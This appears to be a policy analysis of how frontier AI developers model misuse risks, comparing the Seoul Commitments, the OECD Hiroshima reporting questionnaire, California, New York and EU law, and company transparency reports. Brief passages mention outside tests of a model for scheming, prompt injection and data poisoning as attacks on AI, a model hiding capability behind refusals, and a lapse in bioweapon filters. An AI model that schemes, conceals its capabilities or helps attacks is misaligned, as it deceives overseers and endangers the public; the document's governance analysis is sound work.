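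In the February report, Anthropic concludes that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because staying at the frontier lets the company do other useful things. Almost any risk could pass such a test if the company valued its own survival highly enough. This reasoning is closer to the Hiroshima Code's idea of "unreasonable" risk than to the Seoul Commitments' idea of intolerable risk.

### When a test doesn't settle the question

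Anthropic also cites the weakness of current tests as a reason for its looser structure, which asks for a strong overall argument instead of fixed evaluations. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company was less confident than before that its models remained below the threshold for automated research, because its best benchmarks were becoming less able to measure their improving capabilities.

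Astra's score on one biology test could suggest that the model was either safe or dangerous, depending on how OpenAI counted refusals. The model scored 63% on 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning. But Astra had refused to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer, to avoid underestimating the model, the score rose to 90%. Neither score measures how Astra would have done without its refusals.

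After this adjustment, Astra scored above the warning marks on three of the four tests for the High biological level, but OpenAI thought that two of them might have become too easy to be informative. As a precaution, it still treated Astra as High. Astra did not reach the mark on any of the four tests for the Critical biological level. In one, it had to predict how well variants of a harmless virus would assemble, and it scored 0.528 against a mark of 0.600. OpenAI calls this mark preliminary and says it was difficult to choose any mark for some of the other tests.

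Treating an unclear result as a crossing keeps the threshold in force but leads to some unnecessary restrictions. Replacing fixed tests with an overall argument lets a company use better evidence as it appears, but also gives the company more room to reach the conclusion it wants. Because the people weighing the evidence work for the developer, OpenAI's approach is safer when a company can't get independent review.

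### Has the pledge to halt held?

Critics argue that a threshold isn't a limit if a company can move it, or can satisfy it with safeguards designed after a model has reached it. thezvi wants companies to honour their thresholds even when they believe a crossing "should not count", because people in a hurry to release a product will find reasons to believe that. He still credits both OpenAI and Anthropic with release decisions that seemed good given what they knew.

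The reply is that the Seoul companies promised to mitigate risks adequately, not to stop at a threshold in all circumstances. On this view, withholding a model whose safeguards work deprives defenders of a useful tool and makes nobody safer. This interpretation of the text is correct and covers the Astra release, but it doesn't establish that the safeguards were adequate. The release also didn't test the hardest part of the pledge, giving up a model that no safeguard can make safe.

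Anthropic's argument goes further, because it would excuse a company from stopping even when the risk remains too high. The argument is more convincing when rivals have equally dangerous models. Withholding a model that can guide a criminal group through a hospital network undetected removes the danger if no other model can do this, but achieves almost nothing if anyone can download one that does. The argument is also weaker for releasing a model than for developing one, since a company can keep a model for its own safety research without releasing it.

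The larger problem is that every developer can make the same argument about the others. If they all do, nobody stops, even though each might have preferred that they all stop. Anthropic proposes that third parties oversee all frontier developers and decide whether their safety arguments are good enough. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly calls for joint action by the companies combined with government intervention.

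Anthropic's new policy is hard to reconcile with its Seoul pledge, which makes no exception for what competitors do. The company can point out that the Seoul text lets signatories change their approach if they publish the change and their reasons, and that it published both. It could also say that its recommendations for the industry are not its own thresholds. But a pledge that lapses when others behave badly gives the public little protection when they would need it most.

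### What the law now requires

Three laws have made parts of the voluntary system mandatory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's AI Act applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models on the European market. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply with the EU law.

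| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying misuse | Publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, including help with CBRN weapons and some cyberattacks | Largely the same as California | Analyse CBRN, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and search for other risks |
| Acceptance criteria | Describe the company's own thresholds, with no required level | Largely the same as California | Define measurable risk tiers and explain which risks are acceptable |
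| Who enforces it | State attorney general, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | State attorney general, with fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | European Commission, through its AI Office, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| From when | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

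Unlike the Seoul Commitments, California's law defines severity. A risk is catastrophic under the law if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The casualty threshold is far below OpenAI's, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries. A cyberattack on a hospital that killed 100 people would meet the casualty threshold, but the law's cyber provision concerns attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The provision might therefore not cover an attack in which a criminal group directed the model at each step.

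SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes. If a company used its safety framework to comply with the law, the attorney general could enforce a promise in it to halt development. The company could still weaken that promise if it published the change and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic complies through a separate framework, so its Responsible Scaling Policy can remain voluntary.

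A bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", a standard much like the one in the Hiroshima Code. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's law. New York will require companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days.

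The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to the Seoul pledge. Signatories should describe scenarios for each risk, model how the harm would come about, estimate its likelihood and severity, and leave a margin of safety. They should continue to develop or release a model only if they find the risks acceptable. Companies write their own acceptance criteria but must give them to the AI Office, which can question them and demand further evidence. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. A company that doesn't sign still has to assess and reduce the same kinds of risk under the AI Act, and must show the AI Office that its own method is adequate.

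## What the OECD questionnaire asks

Outsiders mostly learn how developers apply the Hiroshima Code from the reporting framework, a public questionnaire that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs. The Code has no penalty like California's, where the state can fine a company that breaks its own safety framework. Version 1 of the questionnaire, from February 2025, asks organisations how they look for risks but not which risks they have found. Version 2.0, from May 2026, adds a question about thresholds that connects the Code to the Seoul Commitments, but an organisation can still answer every question without describing any attacks.

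### From the G7's request to version 2.0

The G7 began work on its promised monitoring tools under Italy's presidency in 2024. Ministers committed to this work in the Trento Declaration of 15 March, and a G7 working group asked the OECD to find a way to monitor organisations that choose to apply the Code. The OECD drafted a questionnaire with experts from business, universities and civil society, and tested it between July and September.

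Twenty organisations from ten countries, including large technology companies, start-ups and auditing firms, took part in the pilot. Their answers stayed confidential, but the OECD's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024) summarises their feedback. Fourteen wanted the OECD to merge repetitive questions. Nine asked for explanations of unclear terms, including "unreasonable risks", and six wanted a better fit with other voluntary schemes, such as the Seoul Commitments. Four were concerned about disclosing confidential or commercially sensitive information.

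The pilot draft, the OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), listed all seven of the Code's risks, including weapons and offensive cyber capabilities, and required organisations to explain how they identified "the risks referenced in Action 1". In this respect it was more demanding than either later version, and a company would have found it awkward to answer without mentioning weapons. The draft also asked about the limits of quantitative tests and when in a system's life organisations ran their evaluations.

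The OECD dropped the list and the question that referred to it before the launch. It gave no reason in its summary of the pilot. The draft printed the same long extract from the Code three times, so the OECD may have cut the list in response to the request for less repetition.

Version 1 of the questionnaire opened on 7 February 2025, in time for the Paris summit. The OECD (2025) asked for the first reports by 15 April and named thirteen developers that had already pledged to complete the questionnaire, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

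After the first round, the OECD tested a revised questionnaire with organisations from seven countries. It launched version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers. A demonstration followed on 2 June at the OECD's own ministerial meeting (OECD, 2026).

### Version 1, question by question

Section 1 of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* (version 1) has eight questions on identifying and evaluating risk. The OECD links the section to Actions 1, 4, 6 and 10 of the Code, which concern risk, information sharing, security and technical standards. It doesn't match individual questions to actions, so the matches below are based on similar wording. Several questions also draw on Action 2, which covers monitoring after release, though the OECD doesn't list it for this section.

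| Question | What it asks | Closest part of the Code | What an organisation can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | How it defines and classifies risks, "such as unreasonable risks" | Action 1 | Which risks it has found, and where it draws the line |
| 1b | How it identifies and evaluates risks, including misuse | Actions 1 and 2 | Who might misuse the system, and by what steps |
| 1c | How it tests whether a system is ready to leave development | Actions 1 and 3 | The result that would stop a release |
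| 1d | Whether it uses incident reports, including those of others | Actions 2 and 4 | What it learned from them |
| 1e | Whether it uses risk metrics, opens its reporting channels to many kinds of people and rewards those who report problems | Actions 1 and 2 | The measurements, and the baseline for comparison |
| 1f | Whether it uses independent experts and accepts outside reports | Actions 1 and 2 | How much access the experts had |
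| 1g | Whether it uses or helps to write technical standards | Action 10 | Which risks the standards address |
| 1h | How it works with others to reduce risks, especially systemic ones | Action 1 | Which risks these are, and how likely |

The word "misuse" appears once in the section, in 1b, beside vulnerabilities, incidents and emerging risks. None of the eight questions mentions weapons or cyberattacks. Section 2 covers cybersecurity, but there the OECD asks how an organisation protects its own systems, for example against the theft of model weights. A developer could answer that part thoroughly without considering whether its model would help criminals break into a hospital network.

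A careful company could still have described such an attack under question 1b or 1c, which are open-ended and have no length limit. A developer that had built a mock hospital network, for example, could have explained the experiment there. But the OECD didn't expect long research. According to the instructions in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, which describe this open-ended format, an organisation needs three to four hours to complete all seven sections.

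The questionnaire is meant to monitor the Code, so the OECD could reasonably have listed the seven risks the Code names and asked organisations which of them they had examined. The questionnaire's other omissions are easier to defend. The OECD had a good reason to keep the questions general, since a school or a consulting firm has no weapons evaluations to report, and it might seem unfair to ask for likelihoods when the Code doesn't require them.

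### Version 2.0, questions 1 to 2B

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* has 31 numbered questions, many with follow-ups. Organisations first state whether they develop models, build applications on top of them or put finished applications to use, and the OECD marks which questions suit each role.

Question 1 again asks how an organisation defines or classifies risks, but now with five boxes to tick. Four are for organisations that keep their own classification of risks, follow an outside standard, consult outsiders or do something else. The other is for those that set capability thresholds at which they require stronger safeguards. Its examples, given in brackets, are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, cyberattacks and "dangerous advanced autonomy capabilities". Weapons and cyber misuse return to the questionnaire only as these examples.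 A company with a threshold for biological weapons alone ticks the same box as one with thresholds for all of these dangers.

In a note to question 1, the OECD also quotes the passage on foreseeable misuse from its AI principles. The passage restores the limit that the G7 left out of the Code and partly provides the explanation of "unreasonable risks" that pilot participants wanted.

Question 2 lists 17 practices for finding and evaluating vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse, before and after release. Four of the items matter most for threat modelling:

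- **Red-teaming.** There are separate boxes for internal and independent red-teaming, and organisations that tick the second should say whether a national AI safety or security institute took part. A footnote defines internal red-teaming as imitating an attack on "an enterprise's security posture". Read strictly, that means attacking the company, not checking whether its model helps someone attack a hospital.
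- **Bottleneck assessments.** The OECD doesn't define the term. It presumably means finding the step that holds attackers up and testing whether the model gets them past it, which is the fourth part of a threat model. It shares a box with "model elicitation", or drawing out the best performance a model can give, so a tick could refer to either.
- **AI agents.** One box covers the risks of systems that act on their own, use tools and plan several steps ahead. An agent of this kind could carry out parts of an attack that a chatbot could only explain.
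- **Groups of agents.** Organisations that assess the risks of agents interacting should also describe how they monitor them.

Question 2A is open-ended and asks how an organisation decides whether to release a model or system. The answer should cover who has the authority, what evidence and criteria they need, and which safeguards must be in place. A good answer would also include the test result that counts as a warning. Under question 2B, organisations explain how they use incident reports to update their risk assessments and correct problems. The Code does not link incident reports to these steps, so 2B improves on it.

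The phrase "threat modeling" appears much later, as a checkbox under question 11.A on cybersecurity. Its examples are data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Both are attacks on an AI system, so a developer can tick the box without having modelled attacks carried out with one.

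| Part of a threat model | Version 1, Section 1 | Version 2.0, questions 1 to 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Actor and resources | Not requested | Not requested |
| Target and harm | Not requested | Optional examples in 1A |
| Steps to the harm | Not requested | Not requested |
| Step at which AI helps | Not requested | An example within one box in 2 |
| Uplift and baseline | Not requested | Not requested |
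| Likelihood and severity | Metrics in general (1e) | Severity as one basis for thresholds in 1A |
| Result that counts as a warning | Testing in general (1c) | Thresholds in 1A, release criteria in 2A |

### How question 1A joins the two instruments

Question 1A asks how an organisation defines "thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, may be considered 'unreasonable'". Most of this wording comes from the Seoul Commitments, which refer to risks that "would be deemed intolerable", but the OECD uses the Hiroshima Code's adjective, "unreasonable", instead. A footnote cites the Seoul Commitments as a model for capability thresholds. The OECD also invites examples of situations in which a system could pose "unreasonable or intolerable risk". Seoul signatories had promised to publish such examples.

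If a developer answers question 1A with a threshold, readers can compare next year's report with it. The Code alone doesn't require developers to set one. The question also applies to organisations that never signed the Seoul Commitments, such as Salesforce and Fujitsu, and to signatories that have been slow to publish a safety framework. Mistral AI, which had none in December 2025, pledged in May 2026 to complete the new questionnaire. The OECD's list of reports, which runs to 19 November, doesn't include one from the company.

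The OECD has adopted only part of the Seoul system. It doesn't ask whether an organisation set its threshold before testing the model, or what the organisation would do if no safeguard were good enough. Question 2A covers the safeguards needed for release, but no question covers the Seoul pledge to stop developing a model. The footnote also allows thresholds based on the severity of harm, defined by impact, reversibility and scale, but doesn't mention likelihood.

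Organisations without formal thresholds may instead describe the policies, decision criteria or governance processes they apply to severe risks. This is sensible for a small firm that builds a scheduling tool on another company's model. But the option is open to organisations of any size or role, so a frontier developer without thresholds could answer a question about intolerable risk by describing only its governance processes.

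A complete answer would contain a threat model and a rule for acting on it. For the hospital attack, the developer would describe the criminal group, the harm and the stages of the attack, and identify the stage where a model would help most. It would then state a baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, estimate how many groups might attempt the attack, and say how much added risk it would accept.

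It would also state which test result means its model has reached the threshold, the safeguards required at that point, the evidence that they work, and what it would do if they didn't. This could fit on a page and, at this level of detail, would teach a criminal very little.

### What the tick-boxes gain and lose

Bogen and colleagues traced some of the vagueness in the first reports to how the OECD had worded its questions. Many, they said, took the form "Does your organization do X?" and drew out little about what companies actually did. They recommended mixing structured and open questions, as version 2.0 now does. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* (November 2026), by three of its staff members, explains that this lets readers count how many organisations report a practice and then read how they carry it out. With version 1, a researcher had to judge from free text whether an organisation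 had the practice.

A tick, however, shows only that a practice exists. A company can tick "internal red teaming" whether its staff spent an afternoon trying to trick a chatbot or months testing on a mock hospital network. A written description would distinguish the two, but version 2.0 uses boxes in place of question 1c of version 1, which required organisations to describe their testing. The nearest open questions concern release decisions (2A) and risk management as a whole (7A). The boxes also show respondents what a good answer looks like, so an organisation that had never heard of bottleneck assessments might start doing them, or might just tick the box.

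In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consider version 2.0 of the questionnaire an improvement but find a more basic gap. The questionnaire doesn't ask organisations which risks they face or which safeguard addresses which risk, so a company could describe its whole process without naming a risk. Their research suggests that companies seldom link safeguards to risks unprompted. They examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies and found that 71 of the top 100 reported some measure against AI risks but rarely tied it to a particular risk.

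In the same study, where companies chose which risks to mention, 85% of general-purpose AI developers acknowledged discrimination as a risk and only 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which a system acts against human intentions. The sample left out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly traded when the researchers drew it up, so these figures don't cover all frontier developers. But they suggest that companies given an open invitation to discuss risk will say more about familiar problems than about rare and severe ones.

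Saeri and colleagues propose that every large company report on a short common list of risks, plus others that depend on its industry and its role in AI. The OECD could do something similar by restoring the question from its pilot draft and letting companies answer "not applicable" if they give a reason. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, organisations already list every control and justify including or excluding it.

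Companies that already comply with European law may not need much extra work to give fuller answers. In the OECD's *Bridging frameworks* (September 2026), Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter report a comparison by the French AI safety centre CeSIA, which found that 80% of version 2.0's questions touch on requirements in the EU's AI Act or its Code of Practice. Of those, 58% align strongly or partly, which is a little under half of all the questions. A developer that has modelled a cyberattack for the EU's AI Office should already have much of the material for question 1A, though it gave that material to a regulator and the OECD publishes the answers it receives.

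### Publication without verification

The OECD publishes every report in full under the submitting organisation's name, and states that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" the content beforehand. Organisations must attest that their answers are true to the best of their knowledge. Under the submission rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check that the organisation comes from an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered all the questions and that its links work, but they don't assess the substance of the answers.

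Organisations that commit to the Code and complete the questionnaire appear on the OECD's website, with their logos, under the "HAIP Brand" (for Hiroshima AI Process). The OECD warns that a listing neither endorses an organisation's practices nor certifies that it complies with the Code. Customers who see a company's logo on an intergovernmental body's website could easily mistake the listing for an endorsement or certification.

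Because the answers are published, organisations must leave out confidential information. Some details of a biological threat model should stay private in any case. The OECD may ask for supporting material that it won't publish, though the rules don't make such requests routine. Confidentiality is a weaker reason for not naming a risk at all because, as Saeri and colleagues point out, a company can acknowledge that a risk applies to it without revealing its defences.

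The OECD can remove an organisation from the list if it goes more than a year without reporting, ignores a request for more information, gives inaccurate answers or acts contrary to its report. Since staff don't check the substance of the answers, a journalist, a regulator or a former employee would probably have to discover any false one. A company that reports a precise threshold and then ignores it risks removal, but one that reports only "robust" testing runs almost no risk because that claim is too vague to disprove.

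## What the leading developers' reports say about misuse

In 2025, five leading developers reported to the OECD on how they look for misuse. None gave a complete threat model for any kind of attack in its answers on risk identification. The companies have published much of the missing detail in longer documents, so the OECD reports understate how much work they have done. But the longer documents also lack some parts of a threat model, such as the likelihood of an attack.

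### The reports and their dates

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon each published a report titled *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* in 2025. Cohere published no report that year. The dates below come from the list on the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page, and the page counts come from Bogen and colleagues.

| Company | Report in 2025 | Pages | Report dated 2 October 2026 |
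|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 15 April | 10 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 15 April | 30 | Yes |
| Google | 18 April | 28 | Probably |
| Microsoft | 15 April | 60 | Yes |
| Amazon | 31 October | 23 | No |
| Cohere | None | – | Yes |

Google's entry for 2026 is uncertain because the OECD's list has a blank in place of one American organisation's name. The same blank appears beside 18 April 2025, the date of Google's first report, so the organisation is probably Google.

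This comparison covers only the 2025 reports because the text of the October 2026 reports was not accessible. It therefore cannot show whether any company's answers have improved.

### The answers against the seven parts

Version 1 of the questionnaire didn't ask for a threat model. The table covers questions 1a to 1g for Microsoft and 1a to 1h for the other developers.

| Part of a threat model | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Amazon |
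|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor and resources | Pointer to website | None for weapons or cyber; mentions "covert influence operations" | "attackers who might target AI systems" | "an actor seeking to develop and deploy" a weapon | "threat actor groups" that Amazon tracks |
| Target and harm | Pointer | "cyber or chemical and biological attacks" | "severe harm from misuse" | Cyberattacks, "including on critical infrastructure" | CBRN, with no target |
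| Steps to the harm | Pointer | None | None | None | None |
| Step at which AI helps | Pointer | None | None | None | None |
| Uplift and baseline | Pointer | None | None | "significant capability uplift", with no baseline | "uplift studies", with no baseline |
| Likelihood and severity | Pointer | "likelihood and potential impact", with no scale | "severe", with no scale | Four risk levels, with no scale | None |
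| Result that counts as a warning | Pointer | "defined risk thresholds", with no values | "alert threshold", with no value | None | Pointer to its thresholds |

No company describes the steps of an attack or identifies the step at which its model would help most. These details largely determine which test a developer should run. Without them, outsiders can't judge whether the testing that companies describe, often at length, targets the right danger.

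Microsoft comes closest to providing a threat model. Its definition of a dangerous cyber capability connects a model's help with an attacker's purpose and a type of harm, "highly disruptive or destructive cyberattacks". The attack on a hospital network would probably qualify. But the "actor" in this definition could be anyone from a lone criminal to an intelligence service, and Microsoft doesn't explain what "significant" uplift is measured against.

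The attackers in Google's and Amazon's answers mostly target the companies' own systems. Google's AI Red Team, for example, uses intelligence on real attackers to look for security weaknesses in AI features. An Amazon team monitors dozens of advanced hacking groups and helps take down their infrastructure. Such groups might also use a language model to attack someone else, so both companies have information that would help them fill in the first part of a threat model. Amazon partly makes this connection when it promises to work with governments and other companies on threat modelling and to update its thresholds as new threats emerge.

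Google doesn't mention biological weapons in any of these answers. It lists self-proliferation, offensive cybersecurity, child safety and persuasion as risks for which it tests its models. Google DeepMind's safety framework of September 2025 does have a threshold for biological weapons, one of the dangers that most worry governments, so someone who read only this report might wrongly conclude that Google had overlooked them.

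### Anthropic's pointers

Anthropic answered seven of the eight questions on risk identification by naming sections of its Transparency Hub, a part of its website about its safety practices. It answered yes to the other, a yes-or-no question on whether it uses incident reports. It wrote answers in its own words on some other topics, including staff training and how users learn that they are talking to an AI system.

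The hub's short section on risk identification lists the dangers that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and compliance framework cover. The next section, on risk assessment, lists nine techniques that Anthropic "may employ". They include red-teaming for misuse such as fraud and incitement to violence, and tests by outside organisations, among them the British and American government institutes.

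Another of the nine techniques is threat modelling. Anthropic says it works with outside experts to develop "detailed threat models", particularly for the high-risk areas in its policy. The hub contains none of these models, and it doesn't describe which attackers Anthropic has in mind, what they would have to do or what they could achieve without Claude.

A separate section on cybersecurity comes closest to the hospital example. Anthropic says there that its safeguards restrict uses with little or no defensive value, such as developing ransomware, and also work that defenders do too, such as searching for software flaws. Security professionals can apply for access to do that work on some models. This gives a rough idea of which requests Anthropic considers dangerous, but it describes a safeguard rather than the attack.

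A reader looking for an actual threat model has to go from the hub to Anthropic's Risk Reports. The first of these appeared in February 2026, so none was available in April 2025.

The main weakness of answering by referring readers to the hub is that the hub can change after the report is submitted. Anthropic last updated it on 23 July 2026, fifteen months after submitting its report, and the compliance framework described there dates from December 2025. Some of the headings have also changed. The report refers to a section called "Information Sharing on Risks and Threats", which is now "Information Sharing on Risks". Unless someone saved a copy of the old hub, the public can't find out what Anthropic's answers were when it submitted the report.

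This also makes the OECD's rules harder to apply. The OECD can remove an organisation from its list for acting contrary to the report it submitted, but a report made up of references to other documents contains few statements that a company could contradict.

Anthropic had a reasonable motive for linking to its hub in the OECD's form. It has signed several sets of commitments that call for much the same information, and the hub marks which commitments each section addresses. A single page is easier to keep up to date than half a dozen separate submissions and less likely to contain contradictions. But Anthropic could have kept these advantages and still left a fixed record by also pasting the relevant passages into the form.

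### OpenAI's scores and red-teamers

OpenAI wrote out its answers, and they include a commitment that outsiders can hold it to. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model with a High capability score needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize associated risks" before OpenAI deploys it. A model with a Critical score needs them before OpenAI develops it further. Astra tested that commitment sixteen months later. But OpenAI's risk identification answers don't define either level, so they would not have helped anyone decide whether Astra was Critical.

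OpenAI also describes a second method, for business risks in general. It sorts risks by type, such as compliance, security, reputational or operational, and rates each by its likelihood and its potential impact on "users, the public, and OpenAI". It then compares the result with set thresholds to class the risk as acceptable, in need of mitigation, or unacceptable. If a risk is unacceptable, OpenAI redesigns the system, refers the decision upwards or avoids the risk.

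This has the form of the risk thresholds that Koessler and colleagues recommend, since it combines likelihood with severity, but OpenAI doesn't publish the limits. OpenAI also rates harm to itself alongside harm to the public, as many companies do in their internal risk registers. This leaves unclear how it would compare a small chance of many deaths with near-certain bad publicity. OpenAI concedes that some risks "resist easy quantification" and gives reputational and ethical harm as examples, although catastrophic misuse may be harder to quantify than either.

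The quantitative measures it mentions are the frequency of flagged outputs, scores for output quality and differences in performance between demographic groups. None of them measures how much more an attacker could do with the model than without it. They are useful for running a product, and a high rate of flagged outputs may reveal that many people are attempting misuse.

OpenAI gives the most detail about red-teaming. Before it launched GPT-4o in 2024, more than 100 outside red-teamers, who came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them, tested versions of the model over several months. That variety helps to reveal safeguards that work in English but fail in other languages. These figures don't show whether any of the testers had the skills of a criminal gang or a weapons programme, how long each one worked, or what they found.

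OpenAI also names outside laboratories that tested its o1 model. Apollo looked for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, and METR examined how well the model could work autonomously and carry out AI research. Of the tests OpenAI describes in these answers, these two have the most specific results to look up, but they mainly concern what a model might do by itself rather than how people might misuse it.

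OpenAI mentions people who have actually misused its models only in its last answer, on cooperation with others. It says it has disrupted covert influence operations that tried to use its models for deception online, and it bans tools that impersonate candidates or local governments. It also reports child sexual abuse material to the authorities. OpenAI is more specific about these harms than about weapons, perhaps because it has seen people attempt them. On biological weapons, it links to its research on an early warning system for threats created with a language model's help, but doesn't summarise the findings.

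### How Google, Microsoft and Amazon describe their tests

Google explains most clearly how to choose a test result that counts as a warning. Its framework defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk. Since Google tests at intervals, a model might pass such a level between tests. Google therefore sets an "alert threshold" that a model should reach earlier, and can change the threshold or test more often if progress speeds up. Google also gives the model extra tools when testing it, to approximate what people will later build with it.

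The hospital attack can illustrate this with invented numbers. If the dangerous level were a 50% success rate at getting through the mock network undetected, and models had been improving by 10 percentage points between rounds, the alert threshold would have to be 40% or lower. If that rate of improvement doubled, the threshold would have to be 30% or lower. Google explains the method but doesn't give the alert threshold for any danger.

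In its OECD report, Google's example of outside testing is Gemini 1.5. Independent groups, including a government body, designed their own tests for the model, with some working full-time and others one or two days a week. By the time of the report, Google had released the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nine days before the report, Fortune (2025) wrote that this model had no model card, the document in which a developer normally publishes its safety results. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Fortune that such failures were especially disappointing from companies that had pledged to follow the G7's Code. Google published a short model card in mid-April, just before the report. Such delays matter because a brief answer to the OECD does less harm if a full account is available elsewhere.

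In its report, Microsoft restates a promise much like the Seoul pledge. If it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently mitigate, it will pause development and deployment until it can. Microsoft sorts models into four risk levels. It may deploy low- and medium-risk models with appropriate safeguards, but high- and critical-risk ones need further review and stronger protection first. The report lists threat modelling as one way Microsoft finds risks, but gives no example.

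Microsoft is much more specific about its automated tests. One AI model plays a hostile user and talks to the system under test. Another model judges each conversation using instructions written by human experts, and Microsoft compares a sample of its verdicts with human ones. Staff use the scores to help decide what to fix.

The method could be useful for many kinds of misuse, but the report's examples are sexual and violent content, self-harm, hate, election information and the copying of protected material such as song lyrics. In all of these, the harm lies largely in the text or image itself, so a judge can recognise it from the output alone. But a judge can't tell from a transcript whether advice on a cyberattack would have got a criminal any further than a search engine would. Microsoft's thorough account of measurement therefore gives little information about the weapons and cyber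 capabilities that the report defines a few paragraphs earlier.

Microsoft calls scientifically valid methods for evaluating generative AI "nascent and rapidly evolving" and warns that many common benchmarks fail to carry over to real-world settings. This answers the question about caveats better than a list of scores would have.

Amazon, like Anthropic, refers readers to other documents, but it summarises its practice before each reference and cites named sections of a formal policy. It mentions uplift studies and says that specialist firms and academics test its models for CBRN dangers. In its answers on risk management, Amazon says it concentrates on CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research. For its Nova Premier model, the firm Nemesys Insights helped with the CBRN assessment and METR helped with the AI research assessment. Amazon doesn't name an outside tester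 for cyber. It concluded that the model was safe to release, but its OECD answers on risk include no scores that readers could use to check this.

### What the longer documents contain

If a company describes an attacker, a baseline or a warning sign in another document but not in its OECD report, the report lacks detail but the company's threat modelling may not. If none of its public documents include the missing part, the company has either not worked it out or kept it private. The table compares four of the reports with a fuller document on one kind of misuse.

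| Company | Misuse area and fuller document | What the document adds | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Biological: Risk Report, February 2026 | Different attackers for known and novel weapons, with a risk rating for each | Published estimates of likelihood |
| OpenAI | Cyber: GPT-6 Astra system card, September 2026 | Three catastrophic scenarios, small and well-funded attackers, detailed test results | The likelihood of any scenario |
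| Google | Cyber: Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 | A tenfold fall in the cost of a high-impact attack as a criterion | An attacker and a severity figure, both absent from the September 2025 revision |
| Amazon | Cyber: Frontier Model Safety Framework, February 2025 | A moderately skilled attacker, the help that matters, and public tools as the baseline | A severity figure |

The strongest evidence that the reports are thin is that they omit details the companies had already published. Google left out its tenfold criterion, which it had published two months before it reported to the OECD and could have stated in one sentence. Amazon's attacker and baseline, also omitted, had been public for eight months. In the *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, Amazon also explains that it first measures the most a model can do and then tests whether its safeguards are adequate. The order matters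 because a model that refuses harmful requests during a test may be capable of more than the test shows. Amazon's report mentions "maximal capability assessments" but doesn't explain them.

OpenAI also could have reported more than it did. Its Preparedness Framework of the same month specifies attackers and a baseline for biological weapons, and puts a figure on severe harm. OpenAI's answers to the OECD cite the framework several times but include none of these details. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers how the company identifies and analyses risks and decides whether to accept them. It sets tiers for cyber offence, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the same four dangers that the EU's Code of Practice singles out. The way OpenAI has organised its work would therefore fit the OECD's questions well.

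The comparison is less conclusive for documents from 2026, because a company may have done the work after it reported. This applies to Astra's system card and to both of Anthropic's Risk Reports. Still, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had been in place since September 2023, and the company could have copied the policy's thresholds into the OECD's form.

Anthropic's second Risk Report, from August 2026, runs to 186 pages according to SiliconANGLE, more than eighteen times the length of the company's OECD report. It also discloses that a safeguard was not in place, a kind of information that no company gave the OECD in these answers. Anthropic uses automated filters, called classifiers, to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on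 the platforms where people give feedback on Anthropic's models. Roughly 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

A threat model should have covered this route, since an attacker who couldn't get past the public filters might have applied for a job as a contractor instead. Anthropic's OECD report could not have mentioned the lapse, which happened later. But the lapse shows that misuse risk depends heavily on who can reach a model and through which channel, and the companies' general descriptions of "safeguards" and "monitoring" leave out those details.

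With Microsoft, it is harder to tell whether the company does little threat modelling or reports little of what it does. Its OECD report already reproduces the main definitions from the company's own framework. In an online summary of its *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, Microsoft says it introduced new threat-modelling practices for AI agents in 2025–2026, but the summary again doesn't describe an attacker, a route of attack or a result.

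The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also suggests that the OECD reports are a poor guide to what companies do. Anthropic earned the highest overall grade and led five of the six areas, although its OECD report was the shortest of the five and a ranking based on the OECD answers would have put it last. OpenAI led the remaining area, risk assessment, because of its broader set of evaluations and its varied use of outside testers. The comparison is limited because the index reflects its reviewers' judgement and appeared in July 2026, fifteen months after four of the OECD reports and about nine months after Amazon's.

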